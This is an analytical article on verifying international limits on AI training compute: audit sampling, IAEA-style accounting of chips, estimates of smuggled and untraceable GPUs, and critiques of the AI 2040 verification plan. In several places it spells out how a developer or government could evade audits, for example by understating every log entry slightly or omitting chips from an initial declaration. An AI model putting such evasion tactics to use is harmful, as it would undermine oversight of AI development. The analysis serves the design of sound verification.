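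This puts the line at 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a 6.2% error and 1.16 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a 10% error. The developer in the example escapes detection 3% of the time with the smaller error and about a quarter of the time with the larger one.

Better measurement helps more than moving the threshold. If the regulator wants both mistakes to be equally likely for these two developers, the lowest chance it can achieve for each mistake is about 5% when the measurement error is 10%, and about 0.5% when the measurement error is 6.2%.

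The right line also depends on the consequence of crossing it. If the consequence is a report or a closer audit, a false alarm does little harm and the line can be below the limit. If the regulator stops a training run or imposes a large fine, it needs stronger evidence. The regulator could use two lines, with an audit above 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a penalty above 1.16 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

For a strict cap, the regulator could instead count the error against the developer by requiring the reported total plus the margin to stay under the limit. The developer could then report up to 0.91 × 10²⁶ FLOP with a 6.2% error, but only 0.86 × 10²⁶ with a 10% error. More accurate records would therefore allow about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of extra training each quarter.

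### How many reports should auditors check?

Auditors can't examine every report closely. If 2% of reports are false and auditors pick n at random, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

So 149 checks are enough. The calculation assumes that the reports to check are chosen at random, that nobody can predict the choice, and that an audit always detects a false report. If audits detect only half of the false reports, the number rises to 299. The calculation also assumes a very large number of reports. With 500 reports, ten of them false, 129 checks would be enough.

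Finding at least one false report is a modest aim. If 100 of 5,000 reports are false, auditors checking 149 would find about three of them. If only provider C's report is false, they have a 3% chance of checking it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, approaches sampling from the other end. Its inspectors work out how many items a state would have to falsify to divert a dangerous amount of material, then choose the sample size accordingly:

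n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items, d is the number the state would have to falsify, and β is the acceptable chance of missing every falsified item. For compute, an item could be a log entry covering 1,000 chips for one day, or about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP. The three providers have 3,600 such entries in 90 days. To report 10²⁵ FLOP of training as inference, the developer would have to falsify about 290 of them. Auditors would need to check fewer than 40 entries for a 95% chance of finding a falsified one. To detect 10²⁴ FLOP with the same probability, they would need to check about 350.

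Sampling therefore finds large frauds fairly easily, provided each false entry is clearly false. A developer could instead understate every entry by 5%, which would hide 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Each sampled entry would then be wrong by less than the measurement error.

#### Targeted checks and large penalties

Auditors usually have some idea where to look, such as at new resellers or sites with odd power readings. If half of the false reports are among the riskiest 10% of all reports, the rate of false reports in that group is 10%, and 29 checks there give the same 95% chance. But a clean result there is weak evidence about the other 90%, and a developer that learns how auditors judge risk will cheat in reports that look low-risk. Auditors should therefore choose at least some of their checks at random.

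If false reports are penalized, audits can aim to make them unprofitable rather than to find one. As with the sale of a false surplus, cheating is unprofitable if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. With 149 checks on 5,000 reports, the penalty has to be about 34 times the gain. Repeated cheating is more likely to be caught, because a provider that files a false report every quarter for three years has about a 30% chance of having at least one audited. However, there may be no fine large enough to deter cheating if the gain is a model that puts the developer ahead of all its rivals.

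### Balancing the books

Samples test individual entries. To test whether a whole inventory adds up, the IAEA uses material accounting. Its glossary of safeguards terms defines "material unaccounted for" as:

opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The agency compares the result with the expected measurement error, and investigates if the difference is too large to be chance. The same balance works for chips:

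| Chips | A | B | C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Additions | 1,000 | 0 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Removals | 400 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Expected closing stock | 20,600 | 11,950 | 8,400 | 40,950 |
| Counted closing stock | 20,600 | 11,700 | 8,400 | 40,700 |
| Unexplained | 0 | 250 | 0 | 250 |

The 400 chips that A sent to C cancel out in the combined column. Auditors still need the balance for each site, because if C had counted 250 chips too many, the combined difference would be zero and would not show B's missing chips.

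Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one important way, because inspectors can count them, like sealed fuel rods, and any discrepancy in the count needs an explanation. The 250 missing chips could perform 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, which is less than 1% of a 10²⁶ limit but over three-quarters of the 10²⁴ limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

The difference between two chip counts can be large. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, unexplained. This doesn't prove that anyone smuggled them, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. But at the example's rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per H100-equivalent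 and 40% utilisation, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 26 days.

#### Measured quantities are harder

FLOP totals are more like the liquids and powders in a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, where every figure is a measurement. The IAEA's glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1% for such plants. A large plant separates about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so the standard error is 80 kg, ten times the amount the agency treats as enough for a possible bomb. The missing amount has to be about 3.3 standard errors, or 260 kg, for the agency to have a 95% chance of detecting it with a 5% false alarm rate. The agency therefore also relies on seals, cameras and more frequent balances.

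By the same rule, a 6.2% error in the three-provider total hides anything smaller than about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is as much as provider C supplies. A 10% error raises that threshold to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Balancing chips and chip-hours can find much smaller gaps than balancing FLOP, so auditors should do that first and then convert the result into FLOP.

#### Where the comparison with plutonium fails

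Plutonium left uncounted last year still exists, so inspectors may yet find it. But an unused chip-hour is gone, and a used one leaves only records and perhaps a model, which can be copied in minutes. The opening and closing stocks in a compute balance can therefore only be chips, and inspectors have to get the hours from logs kept at the time.

The IAEA also has fixed amounts of nuclear material to look for. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent amount for compute, and it would keep falling as algorithms improved. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set a strict limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

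Both methods have a serious weakness in that a balance covers only what somebody declared. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the government ran a secret enrichment programme elsewhere. The agency later obtained wider rights to information and access in many countries, because accurate records at declared sites had not been enough.

### Chips that nobody declared

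Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing capacity and 3% of the world's. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest depends mainly on what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes a share between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

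As a check, Epoch AI made one estimate from chips that left legal supply chains and another from sellers inside China. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks because a few cases appear in both estimates. Combining the two also narrows the interval. Neither estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Other chips are hard to trace even though there is no sign they were smuggled. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, think investigators could also trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A chip with no known owner could be hidden, but it isn't necessarily.

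Looking for buildings can find such chips only at large sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because of their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has the same kind of cooling as hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 might escape notice if its owner tries to conceal it.

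#### What the missing 1.5% could do

*AI 2040*, a scenario that proposes joint US-Chinese control of AI chips, aims to do much better. Its research team estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario. The governments would start with giant data centres, then trace the remaining chips through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips.

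Epoch AI put the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The missing 1.5% would be 300,000. At the example's rate:

300,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 9.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days

With 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the figure would be about twice as high.

| Undeclared H100-equivalents | What the figure represents | Compute in 90 days (FLOP) | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
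|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Smallest site that satellites reliably detect | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 289 days |
| 100,000 | Largest site in the range that might stay concealed | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 29 days |
| 300,000 | 1.5% of the world total | 9.3 × 10²⁶ | 10 days |
| 660,000 | Estimated smuggling to China | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 4 days |
| 1,000,000 | Chips that may have no traceable owner | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 3 days |

In a single quarter, the missing 1.5% could therefore supply more than 900 times the draft treaty's limit and 93 times the European threshold. That is just under 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest proposed limit. These figures assume the owner can make the chips work together. Training one model on all of them would be somewhat less efficient if they were spread across dozens of small sites.

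The result also depends on whose chips the 1.5% is a share of. *Introducing Plan A* sometimes applies the figure to each country's own chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10% of the computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in China, which would be roughly 2 million H100-equivalents. If China hid 1.5% of that, it would have 30,000 hidden H100-equivalents, enough for 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, just under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

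The remainder grows with the stock of chips. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that Epoch AI expects the world's stock to double about every nine months, which would bring it to about 200 million chips by the end of 2028. 1.5% would then be 3 million chips, ten times as many as in the table.

#### Is 98.5% realistic?

This target would be very hard to meet today, because the estimated number of smuggled chips alone is more than twice the allowed remainder. Sales figures can't reveal a gap of 1.5%, because most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two and the totals don't subtract retired chips. The governments would need the manufacturers' production records for each chip.

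Verifiers would also have to look outside working data centres. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, because chips take months to install. The other 4 to 8 million were at least 13 times the allowed remainder. Chips would probably be easiest to hide before they are installed.

Concentrated ownership makes verification easier. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, so verifiers can count most of it by dealing with five companies. Nearly all the difficulty is in the other 29%, where hiding about one chip in 20 would use up the whole 1.5%.

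### Does verification have to find everything?

The supporters of *AI 2040* call its agreement "trustless" because each side could rely on it even if it expected the other to cheat. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that this only changes what each government has to trust. Each would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment, the rules for classifying work, whoever settles disputes and the other government's first declaration of its chips. It would also have to trust the other side not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet.

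The objection about baselines is the strongest, because a balance can't correct a false opening stock. If China leaves 30,000 chips out of its first declaration and keeps them hidden, every later balance will still add up. Classification is a similar problem, since a perfect count of chips doesn't show whether they were used for training. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, says the plan explains in detail how to make compute visible but contains no procedures for making decisions. Someone would have to decide, perhaps with very little time, whether 250 missing chips are a clerical error or the start of a secret project.

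Defenders of verification reply that it doesn't have to find every chip. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that a government would hide as much as it could, but the scenario's researchers estimate that gaining a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5% would take more than a decade, because the hidden project would have so much less compute than the open ones. The agreement only has to last until the two sides have safer ways to manage AI. Harack and colleagues also conclude, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that many international agreements could be verified. The IAEA works to a similar standard. Its model agreement refers to the "timely detection" of "significant quantities" of nuclear material rather than every gram.

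This is a good answer for an agreement meant to prevent one country from racing ahead, but a much weaker one for a fixed limit on training. The 300,000 chips that might need a decade to overtake the rest of the world could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two hours. The decade could also shrink. *Introducing Plan A* itself warns that better chips and algorithms may eventually allow someone to train a dangerous model on a few scattered supercomputers, which it says would make trustless agreements impossible.

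How well the defenders' argument works for a given limit depends on how long a breach takes and how likely discovery is in that time. Suppose whistleblowers and intelligence agencies together have a 5% chance each month of finding a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. The site would take about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the chance of finding it in time is about 39%. For a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, it would take almost eight years, and the chance rises to 99%. For 10²⁴ FLOP, it would take three days, and the chance is about 0.5%.
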